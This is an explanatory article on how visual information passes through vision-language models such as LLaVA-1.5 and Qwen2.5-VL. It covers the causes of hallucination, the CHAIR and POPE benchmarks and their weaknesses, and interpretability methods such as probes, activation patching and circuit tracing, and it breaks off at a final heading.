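# How visual information flows through vision-language models, and why they hallucinate

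## What is a vision-language model, and what is a hallucination?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, read charts and documents, and answer questions about a scene. Most VLMs combine a language model, the kind of network behind a text chatbot, with a separately trained vision encoder, which turns an image into a set of vectors (lists of numbers). Sometimes the text is wrong about the image. It may mention a dog where there is none, or give the wrong colour for a car. Researchers call this hallucination. To explain it, they trace the visual information from the pixels to the answer, which requires access to the vectors inside the model. Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from open-weight models, whose developers have published the trained parameters.

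### From pixels to a word

*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model answers "green" when asked "What colour is the traffic light?" about a photograph of a junction with a red traffic light.

LLaVA-1.5 is a convenient example, which researchers still study in 2026 although newer models have long surpassed it. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built it from a pre-trained vision encoder, a pre-trained language model called Vicuna, and a small network called the connector that links the two.

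LLaVA-1.5 takes in the photograph at 336 × 336 pixels and divides it into a 24 × 24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 pixels square. Its vision encoder is a version of CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. The encoder turns each patch into a vector of 1,024 numbers. Its layers exchange information between patches, so each vector also reflects what surrounds its patch. The language model cannot use these vectors directly, so the connector maps each one into the space that the language model uses for words, where a vector has 5,120 numbers in the version that *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes. The mapped vectors are called visual tokens, and every image produces 576 of them, regardless of how much detail it contains.

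Software splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a learned vector for each. These are the query tokens. The language model then receives a single sequence made up of the visual tokens, the query tokens, and a short marker that opens the model's turn, in that order. Every token passes through the same stack of layers, and the vector that represents a token at a given layer is called its hidden state at that layer. After the last layer, the output layer uses the last token's hidden state to score every entry in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If "red" has the highest probability, the model appends it to the sequence and repeats the procedure for the next token.

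*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, describes two stages of training for the LLaVA family. Developers first train the connector on captioned images while keeping the encoder and the language model frozen. They then fine-tune the connector and the language model on questions and instructions about images. The CLIP encoder doesn't change in either stage, so this training cannot teach it to capture details that it discards.

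### Attention and the causal mask

Inside a layer of the language model, information moves between tokens in only one way, through attention. For each token the layer computes three vectors from the hidden state: a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. (The query vector is a standard term of attention and has no special connection with the query tokens; every token has one.) The score that token p gives to token q is

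score(p, q) = (query vector of p · key vector of q) / √d + M(p, q)

where d is the length of the vectors and M is a mask. Softmax turns p's scores into weights that add up to one, and the layer updates p's hidden state with the weighted sum of the value vectors. When the weight on q is large, researchers say that p attends to q. A layer runs many such operations side by side, called attention heads, and then a feed-forward network processes each token on its own.

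The causal mask sets M(p, q) to 0 if q is at or before p in the sequence, and to minus infinity if q comes later. Softmax turns minus infinity into a weight of exactly zero, so no token can attend to a later one. As *What's in the Image?* (Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, 2024) explains, information in a VLM can therefore pass from the visual tokens to the query tokens, and from both to the words of the answer, but not in the reverse direction.

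The visual tokens come before the question, so the question cannot influence them. Whether the user asks about the traffic light or the number of pedestrians, the 576 visual tokens have the same hidden states at every layer. A person who hears the question can look at the traffic light again, but in LLaVA-1.5 the relevant information has to be picked out in the query tokens or later, using only what the visual tokens already hold.

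This happens because the image comes before the question in the prompt. If the question came first, the mask would let the visual tokens attend to it. Some newer models also loosen the mask within the image. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) let the visual tokens of an image attend to one another in both directions, but those tokens still cannot attend to a question that follows the image.

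### Other ways of joining image and text

LLaVA-1.5 has an adapter design, named after another term for the connector. Like most current VLMs, it inserts visual tokens into the text sequence. The older cross-attention design, which *Flamingo* (2022) made popular, keeps the image vectors out of the sequence and adds layers that let the text tokens read from them. *CASA* (Böhle, Royer and colleagues, 2025) notes that the image vectors in a plain cross-attention model do not change from layer to layer, whereas inserted visual tokens go through every layer as words do. This difference affects any attempt to trace visual information through the model.

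Natively trained models learn from images and text together from an early stage, instead of joining two finished networks. Kimi K3, for example, trains its vision encoder from scratch along with the language model, while encoder-free models feed image patches almost directly into the language model. Brown and colleagues found that, with equal compute, an encoder trained from scratch did as well as a pre-trained one, but encoder-free models did worse on visual questions. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, expect encoder-free models to catch up with far less compute than today's flagship models use. They also found that the early layers of the language model take over the encoder's work, so findings about the layers of a LLaVA-like model may not hold for encoder-free models.

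### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is output that the image does not support. In *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024) sort hallucinations by what the model gets wrong. An object hallucination names something absent, such as a laptop on a table that has none. An attribute hallucination gets a property wrong, such as describing a man as "long-haired" when he isn't. Calling a red traffic light "green" is also an attribute hallucination. A relation hallucination misstates where things are relative to each other, such as placing a bicycle "in front of" its owner when it is somewhere else. Their examples also include wrong counts, such as four birds where the picture has three, which make a natural fourth kind.

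Leaving something out is not a hallucination, since a caption is a summary and need not list every object in the scene. The term applies regardless of the cause, so a model that cannot make out the lamp and a model that ignores it are both hallucinating if they wrongly answer "green".

### Measuring hallucination with CHAIR and POPE

Two measures dominate the literature, and both deal with objects only. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced CHAIR, which checks the objects that a model names in a caption. It relies on MSCOCO, a collection of photographs in which annotators marked 80 kinds of object. A program finds the words in the caption that stand for one of the 80 kinds, with the help of a list of synonyms, and compares them with the annotations and with captions that people wrote. CHAIR comes in two versions:

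CHAIRi = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions with a hallucinated object / all captions

One of their photographs shows a woman on the phone, with no bench. A model wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench". The caption mentions three objects (person, phone, bench) and the bench is absent, so CHAIRi is 1/3. Another model wrote only "A woman is talking on a cell phone", which mentions two objects, both present. Together, the two captions have a CHAIRi of 1/5 and a CHAIRs of 1/2.

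The example also shows that a model can get a good score by mentioning fewer objects. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) gave the original LLaVA two prompts that mean nearly the same thing, "Generate a short caption of the image" and "Provide a brief description of the given image". With the second prompt, the average caption grew from 64 to 91 words and CHAIRi rose from 10.5% to 18.8%.

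Their alternative, POPE, replaces captions with questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" The standard version uses 500 MSCOCO photographs and six questions for each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are not. The three sets of questions differ in how the absent objects are chosen. One set picks them at random, the "popular" set uses the most common objects in the whole collection, and the "adversarial" set uses the objects that most often appear with those in the picture. For a photograph of a kitchen without a refrigerator, the adversarial set is likely to include a question about a refrigerator.

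POPE's main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes"):

F1 = 2 × correct yes / (2 × correct yes + wrong yes + wrong no)

*Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (Jayakumar and Thilak, 2026) gives the full counts for LLaVA-1.5-7B, the version with seven billion parameters, on the adversarial set. Its F1 is 2,348 / (2,348 + 182 + 326), or 82.2%. The table compares it with two imaginary models that ignore the image.

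| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Always "yes" | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct "yes" | 1,174 | 1,500 | 0 |
| Wrong "yes" | 182 | 1,500 | 0 |
| Correct "no" | 1,318 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Wrong "no" | 326 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Accuracy | 83.1% | 50% | 50% |
| Precision | 86.6% | 50% | undefined |
| Recall | 78.3% | 100% | 0% |
| F1 | 82.2% | 66.7% | 0% |

A model that always answers "yes" finds every object and gets an F1 of two thirds, while one that always answers "no" gets zero, even though neither model's answers depend on the image. When Li, Du and colleagues ran POPE in 2023, MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to every popular and adversarial question, and the original LLaVA answered "yes" to 99% of the adversarial ones. Liu, Li and colleagues blamed LLaVA's bias on a lack of yes/no questions in its training data.

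A milder bias towards "yes" is harder to spot. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took photographs from MSCOCO's training set and covered one object in each with a black patch. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" for 95% of the objects when they were visible, but also for 51% of them when they were covered. Some of the bias doesn't depend on the image at all. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) reports a high share of "yes" answers even when the model receives no image. A correct "yes" is therefore weak evidence that a model used the image, and readers of a POPE score also need to know the share of "yes" answers.

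Small differences in POPE scores may also not be meaningful for other reasons. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, checked the labels by hand and found 9.3% of the "yes" labels wrong and another 13.8% ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" labels. With corrected labels, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth place among 17 models in average F1. Scores also depend on how a program reads off the answer. Jayakumar and Thilak got 82.2% for LLaVA-1.5-7B when they scored the words that the model produced. They got 76.1% from the same run when they compared the scores of the vocabulary entries for "yes" and "no" without a preceding space, neither of which the model produced in 9,000 answers. For five of the six published methods for reducing hallucination that they surveyed, the claimed adversarial gain is smaller than that gap, and none of the six papers states how the answers were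 read off.

### Where the red light can get lost

Neither measure shows why the model answered "green". The error could have arisen at several points between the pixels and that word. A distant traffic light may cover only a few pixels, and at 336 × 336 its red may blur into the sky. The encoder may drop the colour even if the pixels show it clearly. Liu, Xue and colleagues note that CLIP's training favours the most prominent objects over background, number and spatial relations. The connector may distort the encoder's output or compress it into too few vectors (*Flamingo*'s connector outputs 64 for an image of any size).

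Even if the visual tokens over the lamp still encode the red after all this, the query tokens and the last token may attend mainly to other patches, such as a green shop sign next to the light. Or the information may reach them but be outweighed by the language prior, the model's expectation of what is likely regardless of the image. Rohrbach and colleagues found signs of this in 2018, in captioning models much simpler than today's. One model described "a plate of food with broccoli and a fork" where there was no fork. A classifier given only the image predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while a language model given only the preceding words ranked "fork" first.

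Veikherman and colleagues use this distinction to divide errors into representation failures, where the model's visual representations lack the evidence needed for the right answer, and utilization failures, where the evidence is there but the model still answers wrongly. Better encoders and higher resolution help with representation failures, but do little for a model that already represents the red light in its visual tokens and still answers "green". They estimate that utilization failures are the more common kind in the two models they tested.

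Researchers cannot tell the two apart from the answer alone, so they have to search the hidden states for the missing "red". The causal mask helps, because visual tokens that precede the question cannot contain information from its wording, but the search is still not conclusive. A probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from hidden states, may predict "red" only because traffic lights are often red. It may also miss a signal that the model could have used.

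## How is visual information traced inside a model?

If a researcher can read "red" from one of a VLM's hidden states when the model receives the photograph of the red traffic light, they might draw any of three conclusions, which are easy to confuse. The weakest is that the information is present, meaning that the hidden state differs in some readable way between red and green lights. A stronger conclusion is that the model could use the information, so that the later layers would still produce "red" if they had no other evidence. The strongest is that the model does use it, so that its answer in an ordinary run depends on this hidden state. Information can be present without ever affecting an answer, and a model may be able to use information that it does not normally use.

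Attention maps, the logit lens and probes only read what is inside the model, so at best they show that information is present. Knockout and patching change something inside the model and measure the effect on the answer.

### Attention maps

An attention map shows which parts of an image a token attends to. To make one for LLaVA-1.5, a researcher takes the last token's attention weights on the 576 visual tokens at some layer, averages them over the attention heads, arranges them in the original 24 × 24 grid and lays the grid over the photograph. A bright spot over a lamp means the last token attended to the visual token there.

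It is tempting to conclude that the model based its answer on the lamp. But the weight only sets how much of that token's value vector the layer copies, and the value vector may be short or have nothing to do with colour. Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, use a measure that takes the value vector into account:

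contribution of q to p = sum over heads of (weight of p on q) × (value vector of q) × (output matrix of the head)

The output matrix maps a head's result back into the space of the hidden states, so the contribution is the vector that attention to q adds to p's hidden state.

Even a large contribution may not affect the answer. In *Seen but Unsaid*, Zhaoning Zhang (2026) studied a task in which the model matches a marked point or shape in one image with one of four candidates in a second image. Zhang identified 32 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B and 16 in InternVL3.5-8B, two recent open-weight models, through which the second image's tokens receive information from the first. Changing where these heads attended within the first image, while keeping their total attention to it the same, lowered accuracy by 15 to 32 percentage points. The same change to other heads with a similar amount of attention on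 the first image lowered accuracy by at most 7 points.

The position of a bright spot can also be misleading, because the encoder mixes information between patches. A visual token over the sky may contain information about the lamp. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) notes this caveat about its own experiments on visual tokens.

### The logit lens

The scores that the output layer gives to the vocabulary are called logits. The logit lens applies the same output layer to a hidden state from an earlier layer ℓ:

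word probabilities at layer ℓ = softmax(W · norm(h))

Here h is the hidden state, W is the output layer's matrix, and norm is the rescaling the model applies just before that layer. The result is the word the model would produce if it skipped all the remaining layers.

Che, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Counting Circuits*, used the lens to follow a count through Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open-weight model with 28 layers. They showed the model images of black dots and asked for the number. At the last token, the right number first appeared among the ten highest-scoring words somewhere between layers 19 and 26, and ranked first only in the last two layers. They also built HeadLens, a version for single attention heads that sets the output of all other heads to zero before decoding.

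*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) showed with LLaVA-1.5 that the logit lens also works on visual tokens. If the lens doesn't find "red" in a visual token, that is only weak evidence that the colour is missing, because the connector's output does not correspond to words and a hidden state may hold the colour in a form that the output layer cannot read. LatentLens, a more recent method, instead compares visual tokens with the hidden states of words in running text.

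The lens can also mislead when it finds the right answer. In *Encoded but Disconnected*, Genpei Zhang (2026) applied it to the last token when models got POPE questions wrong. The right answer had the highest score in at least one middle layer in 74.5% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's errors, 91.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's and 68.5% of InternVL3-8B's. But when a model wrongly answered "no", the middle layers gave "yes" in 95% to 100% of cases, and when it wrongly answered "yes", they gave "no" in fewer than 5%. Middle layers that favoured "yes" on every question, whatever the image, would produce the same pattern, so the high overall rates don't establish that the models had the right answer and lost it.

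### Linear probes

A probe does not depend on the output layer. To build one for the colour of traffic lights, a researcher runs the model on many labelled photographs, saves the hidden state at a chosen layer and position, and trains a small classifier on part of the collection:

class probabilities = softmax(A · h + b)

The classifier learns only the matrix A and the vector b. Its accuracy on the remaining photographs measures how well a linear rule can recover the colour from that hidden state. Repeating the procedure for each layer shows where the colour becomes readable.

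Some of that accuracy may have nothing to do with the model. A probe can profit from the fact that most of the lights are red, and one with many parameters can also fit accidents of a small collection. Researchers therefore train a second probe on a control task, for example the same hidden states with shuffled labels, and report the difference:

selectivity = accuracy with true labels − accuracy with control labels

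Shuffling does not rule out every misleading probe result. The red lamp is at the top of an ordinary traffic light, so a probe for "red" may be detecting the position of the lit lamp rather than its color. A probe may also succeed because the task is easy to do from the pixels alone. Che and colleagues point out that on simple synthetic images, a probe can count objects with over 99% accuracy before the language model has processed anything.

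Probes can also have information that the model lacks. In one of Zhaoning Zhang's tasks, the model had to find the exact copy of a marked shape among abstract squiggles. Qwen3-VL-8B chose correctly 41% of the time, where guessing gives 25%. A readout that compared hidden states at the annotated positions of the shapes scored 100%. This gap doesn't show that the model lost that much information, because the researcher had supplied the positions to the readout. The copies also had identical pixels, so the readout was already close to perfect at the output of the vision encoder. A probe that received only the hidden state from which the model answers scored 64%.

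Part of the remaining gap could come from a habit such as preferring the letter A. Zhang corrected for this by fitting a small classifier to the model's own scores for the four letters, which left a gap of 21 points. With photographs instead of squiggles, the same comparison left almost no gap. So in the artificial task the answer was readable but missing from the output, while in the realistic tasks there was little sign of a hidden answer at that position.

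Zhang then tested whether the model used the information the probe read. Removing the part of the hidden state the probe relied on, or amplifying it up to fourfold, changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Pushing the same hidden state towards a different letter did switch some answers, so the layer could affect the output. The probe was reading information from a part of the hidden state that had no measurable effect on the output.

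### Removing the image as a control

A probe trained on a VLM's hidden states may read something that came from the question. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, argue that probes and steering both overstate how much a model relies on the image, and that researchers should repeat their tests without it. (Steering means changing a hidden state along a chosen direction during a run, to push the answer one way.)

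Liao and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B where one object is relative to another from the camera's point of view, and separated the questions by direction. Probes could decode all three directions from the hidden state at the answer position, and were most accurate for above/below, at 94%. Yet the model answered only 59% of the two-option above/below questions correctly. When the researchers amplified the above/below signal in layers 20 to 24, accuracy rose to 79% without any training. This looks like a clear example of a model encoding visual information that it fails to use in its answers.

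They then replaced each photograph with a gray rectangle of the same size. Amplifying the signal still raised accuracy by 19 points, compared with 21 with the photograph. The table shows the model's accuracy before steering, averaged over the two answers so that always giving the same answer scores 50%. The last column shows its accuracy when it received a real photograph from a different question.

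| Direction | Probe, real image | Model, real image | Model, gray image | Model, wrong photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left/right | 84.9% | 82.6% | 50.7% | 50.7% |
| Above/below | 94.1% | 69.8% | 70.3% | 68.6% |
| Front/back | 77.2% | 31.6% | 46.3% | 45.7% |

For left/right, the model depends on the image and mostly gets the answer right. For above/below, the image makes no difference. Liao and colleagues attribute these answers to a default towards "above", but always answering "above" would score 50% in this table, so the model must be getting some answers from the wording of the questions. For example, a lamp is usually above a table. For front/back, the model does worse with the image than without it, because it picks up a real visual cue and turns it into the wrong answer.

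The pattern held in all but the weakest of thirteen other models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, though not all of them fell below chance on front/back questions. The pattern also depends on the task. Qwen2.5-VL-7B used the image and answered correctly on a different set of questions about which object is closer.

The gray-image test is convincing evidence that the steering result did not come from recovered visual information. It is weaker evidence about the probe, because a model can represent something visual and still answer from the wording. Settling that requires running the probe itself on gray images. Zhaoning Zhang did this in the matching task, and the probe's accuracy fell to 31.5% or less, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

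The control can also support a result. *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026) applied it to a patching experiment on spatial questions, and most of the effect disappeared with a blank image, as expected if the patched signal was visual. However, a degraded image is a poor substitute for a missing one. *Seeing without Looking* found that seven models scored close to chance on three benchmarks without an image, but well above chance with a heavily masked or noisy one. Liao and colleagues' use of the wrong photograph is a useful additional control because the model still receives an ordinary image.

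### Attention knockout

Attention knockout blocks chosen connections and measures how much worse the model gets. It uses the mask M from the attention formula, which already prevents tokens from attending to later ones:

M′(p, q) = −∞ if the connection from q to p is blocked, and M(p, q) otherwise

A researcher can test whether the last token needs to attend directly to the visual tokens by setting M′ to minus infinity between the last token and every visual token, then comparing accuracy before and after. The change can apply to one layer, a range of layers or all of them.

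If blocking a connection doesn't lower accuracy, the model can do without that connection but may still normally use it, contrary to what many readers assume. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example. Patching showed that when Qwen3-VL-4B named objects, the last token took the object's identity directly from the visual tokens. Blocking that connection at every layer did not lower accuracy, because the model fell back on information in the query tokens.

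A drop in accuracy is also ambiguous. Attention weights must add up to one, so blocking some tokens raises the weight on the others, and the resulting hidden state may be unlike any from training. Zhaoning Zhang avoids the first problem by moving attention around within an image instead of removing it. In a separate check, Zhang found that accuracy fell in cases where the hidden states kept their normal length.

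Researchers can also remove a token's content and leave its connections alone. Neo and colleagues replace visual tokens with an average visual token, computed from 50,000 images. They prefer this to a vector of zeros because visual tokens typically have much larger magnitudes than text tokens, and the average preserves that magnitude. Both this method and cutting connections are limited because the encoder mixes information between tokens, so removing the tokens over the lamp can leave information about it in neighbouring tokens.

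### Activation patching

Activation patching copies hidden states from one run of the model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure for language models, and it carries over to images with few changes:

1. Choose two images that call for different answers to the same question.
2. Run the model on the first image, the source, and save its hidden states.
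3. Run the model on the second image, the destination, but overwrite the hidden states of chosen tokens at a chosen layer with the saved ones.
4. Let the later layers continue as usual and see how far the answer moves towards that of the source.
5. Repeat for other layers and groups of tokens.

Salazar and colleagues measure the movement with a restoration score, which they limit to the range from 0 to 1:

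restoration score = (P(patched) − P(destination)) / (P(source) − P(destination))

Each P is the probability of the source's answer in one of the three runs.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A model is asked for the colour of the traffic light in a photograph. It gives "green" a probability of 0.05 when the light is red and 0.85 when it is green. Copying the hidden states of all visual tokens at layer 12 from the green-light run into the red-light run raises the probability of "green" to 0.69.

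restoration score = (0.69 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05) = 0.64 / 0.80 = 0.80

The patch moved the answer 80% of the way towards "green", so the later layers evidently use something in the visual tokens at layer 12 that differs between the two photographs.

The score depends on the scale used, which is one reason it doesn't show that the visual tokens contain 80% of the information about the colour. If the patch had raised the probability only to 0.20, the score would be 0.19 on the probability scale but 0.33 on the scale of logit differences (the logit of "green" minus the logit of "red"), assuming that those two words share all the probability. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses logit differences.

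The example also does not prove that the patch carried colour, because patching traces whatever differs between the two images, including the position of the lit lamp. A careful researcher would add a pair of images in which only the colour changes, such as a single lamp that turns from red to green.

The effect of patching also depends on the layer. Before the first layer of LLaVA-1.5's language model, replacing every visual token amounts to replacing the image, so the score is 1 by construction. The layer where the score starts to fall is more informative. Che and colleagues patched Qwen2.5-VL-7B using 100 pairs of images that had the same layout but different numbers of dots, such as three and five, and counted how often the answer switched to the other image's number. In the early layers, the image tokens controlled the answer. From layer 15, their influence dropped sharply and the last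 token's influence rose, peaking at layer 23, as the count moved from the image tokens to the last token.

### Sufficient or necessary

When one of the two inputs is damaged, the direction of copying affects what a patch can show. Copying states from the intact run into the damaged one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer, while copying in the other direction tests whether the overwritten states were necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give different results.

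Damaging tokens and restoring them can give different results. If the visual tokens and the query tokens both hold the colour and either is enough, damaging only the visual tokens has no effect. They therefore seem irrelevant, even though restoring them alone brings "red" back. If the answer needs both groups, because one holds the colour and the other identifies the object in question, restoring either alone does nothing, while damaging either destroys the answer. Language models also contain backup components that become active when others fail, and these can hide part of an effect.

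If a researcher splits all the tokens into two groups, image and text, some of these experiments are the same. Damaging the image tokens in an intact run produces the same mixture of damaged image tokens and intact text tokens as restoring the text tokens in a damaged run. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares this mixture with the opposite one, intact image tokens with damaged text tokens, and interprets the offset between the two results as redundancy.

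The choice of pairs can even decide the result in advance. Genpei Zhang tested whether the correct answers that the logit lens had found in middle layers affect the output. Zhang copied hidden states from questions a model had got right into its runs on questions it had got wrong, and counted how often the answer became correct. This happened 0 of 50 times for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 0 of 44 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and at most 1 of 50 for InternVL3-8B. Zhang concluded that the answers in the middle layers do not affect the output.

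But Zhang deliberately used only source questions whose correct answer was the opposite of the target question's. If the correct answer is "yes" and the model wrongly answers "no", the source is a question that the model correctly answers "no". Copying its hidden states should push the answer further towards "no", so the near absence of corrections is to be expected whether or not the middle layers matter.

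### Noise or a matched image

Early patching experiments on language models damaged the input by adding random noise to the vectors of a few words. The obvious extension to images is to add noise to the visual tokens. *Dual-Pathway Circuits*, for example, adds noise with three standard deviations to all of them, which reduces accuracy to chance.

Basu and colleagues note, however, that in text the noise usually affects fewer than five tokens, whereas LLaVA has 576 visual tokens and their other model, a multimodal version of Phi-2, has 729. With so many tokens corrupted, they found it hard to recover the answer by restoring parts of the network, so the traces showed little. Their alternative, MultimodalCausalTrace, leaves the image intact and changes words in the question.

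Noise also removes the colour of the light along with the light itself, the street and any sign that the input is a photograph. If restoring a component brings "red" back, that component may have supplied any of these. Swapping in a matched image with a green light keeps most of the scene the same, so the effect has to come from what differs. Results from noise also depend on how much is added. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that language models can recover the right answer when the noise is only slightly too weak, and strong noise produces hidden states that the later layers never received in training.

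Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) compared noise with matched pairs in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, using LLaVA-1.5-7B and an older model, BLIP. The images in each pair are meant to differ in one element, such as whether a puppy or a goat is lying on grass. The feed-forward networks in the middle layers had a strong effect when the researchers used these pairs, but with noise only the last layers seemed to matter. They trust the pairs more, partly because earlier work on language models had also found the middle layers important. That is a fairly weak reason, since a VLM might work differently, but the comparison shows that the type of damage can change which layers seem to matter. The backgrounds of real photographs also vary within a pair, but pairs in which an image generator had edited a single element gave similar results.

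Noise can also make a model work in a way that it normally doesn't. Salazar and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-4B an image of pure noise and copied in the query tokens' hidden states from a run on a real photograph. The model named the object in the photograph correctly in 82% of cases, so the query tokens held enough information to answer. When they replaced the noise with a photograph of a different object, the model's answer matched the copied query tokens only 3% of the time and the visual tokens 97% of the time. The noise experiment shows that the model can use the query tokens, and the second experiment shows that it ordinarily relies on the visual tokens. The second conclusion still assumes that the model processes the patched input normally, even though it mixes two images in a way that no real input would.

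### Attribution patching

Patching every visual token separately at each of the 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B takes 576 × 32 = 18,432 runs for a single pair of images. Attribution patching estimates all these effects from one run on each image and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find how a small change in each number would affect the output. For a token at a given layer:

estimated effect ≈ (h(source) − h(destination)) · gradient of m at h(destination)

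Here m is the measure of interest, such as the logit of "green" minus the logit of "red". The gradient gives the effect on m of a tiny change in the hidden state, and the formula assumes this effect grows at the same rate all the way to the source's hidden state.

That assumption can fail badly. In the invented example, the patch raised the probability of "green" from 0.05 to 0.69, a change of 0.64. Even if the patch had a perfectly linear effect on the logits, attribution patching on probabilities would estimate a change of only about 0.18, because near 0.05 the probability reacts weakly to changes in the logits. Using logit differences for m solves this problem, but attention weights also pass through a softmax, so the approximation can fail there in the same way. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend such approximations for speeding up a search in a large model. It makes sense to check the strongest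 candidates, and some of the weak ones, with real patches.

### Circuit tracing

Copying a whole hidden state transfers the lamp's colour along with its position, brightness and everything else in that vector. Circuit tracing tries to separate these properties by describing a vector as a combination of a few active features from a very large set. Each feature ideally stands for one thing, and circuit tracing follows its influence through the network.

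Two kinds of small network can find the features. Both compute

f = ReLU(W₁ · x + b₁)

y′ = W₂ · f + b₂

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training keeps only a few entries of f active at a time. A sparse autoencoder learns to make y′ equal to x, so it breaks down a vector that is already there. A transcoder learns to make y′ equal to what the layer's feed-forward network produces from x, so it imitates a step of the computation and can take that step's place.

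Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, brought the method from language models to VLMs. They trained a transcoder for each of the 34 layers of Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open-weight VLM from Google, and substituted it for the feed-forward network, with at most 48 features active per token. For a given image and prompt, they then froze the attention weights and the other nonlinear steps at their current values. This makes the network linear around that input, so that the influence of one feature on a later one is a simple product:

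influence of s on t = activation of s × (output vector of s · J · input vector of t)

Feature s writes its output vector into the hidden state, and t responds to the direction given by its input vector. J describes how the frozen network carries a change from s to t. The influences form a graph that leads from the image and the prompt to the answer. Researchers prune this graph, look at the images and words that activate each feature most, and group similar features by hand into a circuit.

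Features that combined what something looks like with what it means appeared only from about layer 20. An image of the sum 1 + 2 activated features for the shape of a "3" in the middle layers. An image of Mars activated features for space shuttles, although it contained no shuttle. When Yang and colleagues suppressed the Mars features and activated those for Earth, the later features and the answer changed to match.

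In one of their cases, the model hallucinates when given a picture of a hand with six fingers, answering as if there were five. The tracing suggests that the vision encoder strongly emphasises "hand", and that hand features activate the features for "five", which outweigh the model's counting features. If so, the encoder and the language prior both contribute to the error. However, this is an interpretation of one case, and people grouped the features.

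The method has other limits. Yang and colleagues intervened on a version of the model with transcoders inserted, which only approximates the original. Their graphs include the approximation error as separate nodes, which nobody can interpret. Because the attention weights are frozen, a graph shows what passed from one token to another, but not why a head attended to the lamp rather than the shop sign. Producing one graph also takes 20 minutes on an H100, a data-centre chip, and finding out what its roughly 1,000 features respond to takes another 20 hours of computing.

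In *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) compared transcoders with sparse autoencoders in the same Gemma model, using 40,960 features per layer. They scored each image patch for its influence on a word in a caption by multiplying each feature's activation by the gradient along its output vector. They then removed the ten highest-scoring patches. In the examples shown, removing the patches chosen using transcoders changed the word's probability more than removing those chosen using sparse autoencoders.

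As a check, they also paired questions that need no image, such as "What is 20 + 30?", with an unrelated photograph. Removing the top patches had almost no effect, so the method does not find visual influence everywhere.

Finally, they tested whether the shape of the graphs could be used to detect hallucinations. They used 150 of the model's answers, 100 of which GPT-5 had labelled as hallucinated. A classifier using five properties of the graph, such as how far apart connected tokens are, reached an AUC of 0.68. This means it gave a random hallucinated answer a higher hallucination score than a random correct one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The average differences between the two groups were small. For example, connected tokens were 64 positions apart in hallucinated answers and 70 in correct ones.

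## What do the visual tokens contain?

When the photograph of the traffic light enters the vision encoder, only the few patches that cover the lamp contain its red. The encoder's attention has no causal mask, so information about the red can spread from those patches to any other.

### How information spreads inside the encoder

Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, measured this spread with activation patching. They generated scatter plots with 1 to 16 coloured shapes on a white background and asked five kinds of question, such as how many points there are or where the red square is. For pairs of plots that differed only in their data points, they patched the encoder's vectors at the positions of the points and counted how often the answer switched. They did this at each encoder layer of LLaMA-3.2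 11B, LLaVA-OneVision 7B and InternVL3 14B.

At layer 0, the answer switched every time in all three models and all five tasks, but as Tartaglini and colleagues note, a swap before the first attention step just replaces the image. In the later layers, copying only the vectors over the data points became less and less effective compared with copying the whole layer, while copying all the other vectors worked as well as before or better. Copying the whole layer beat copying either group alone, so the models needed information from both.

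An empty white background may encourage this. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) reports that large, well-trained encoders produce a few output vectors with an unusually large norm (length), which tend to lie over uniform background. A classifier given one of these vectors was much more accurate than one given an ordinary vector, which suggests that they hold more information about the whole image. They also hold less about their own patch. The proposed explanation is that the encoder learns which patches are redundant and uses them to store global information, much as a processor uses registers. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traced the large norms to a small set of neurons.

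A language model could therefore get information about an object either from the tokens over that object or mainly from a few storage tokens in the background.

### Removing the tokens over an object

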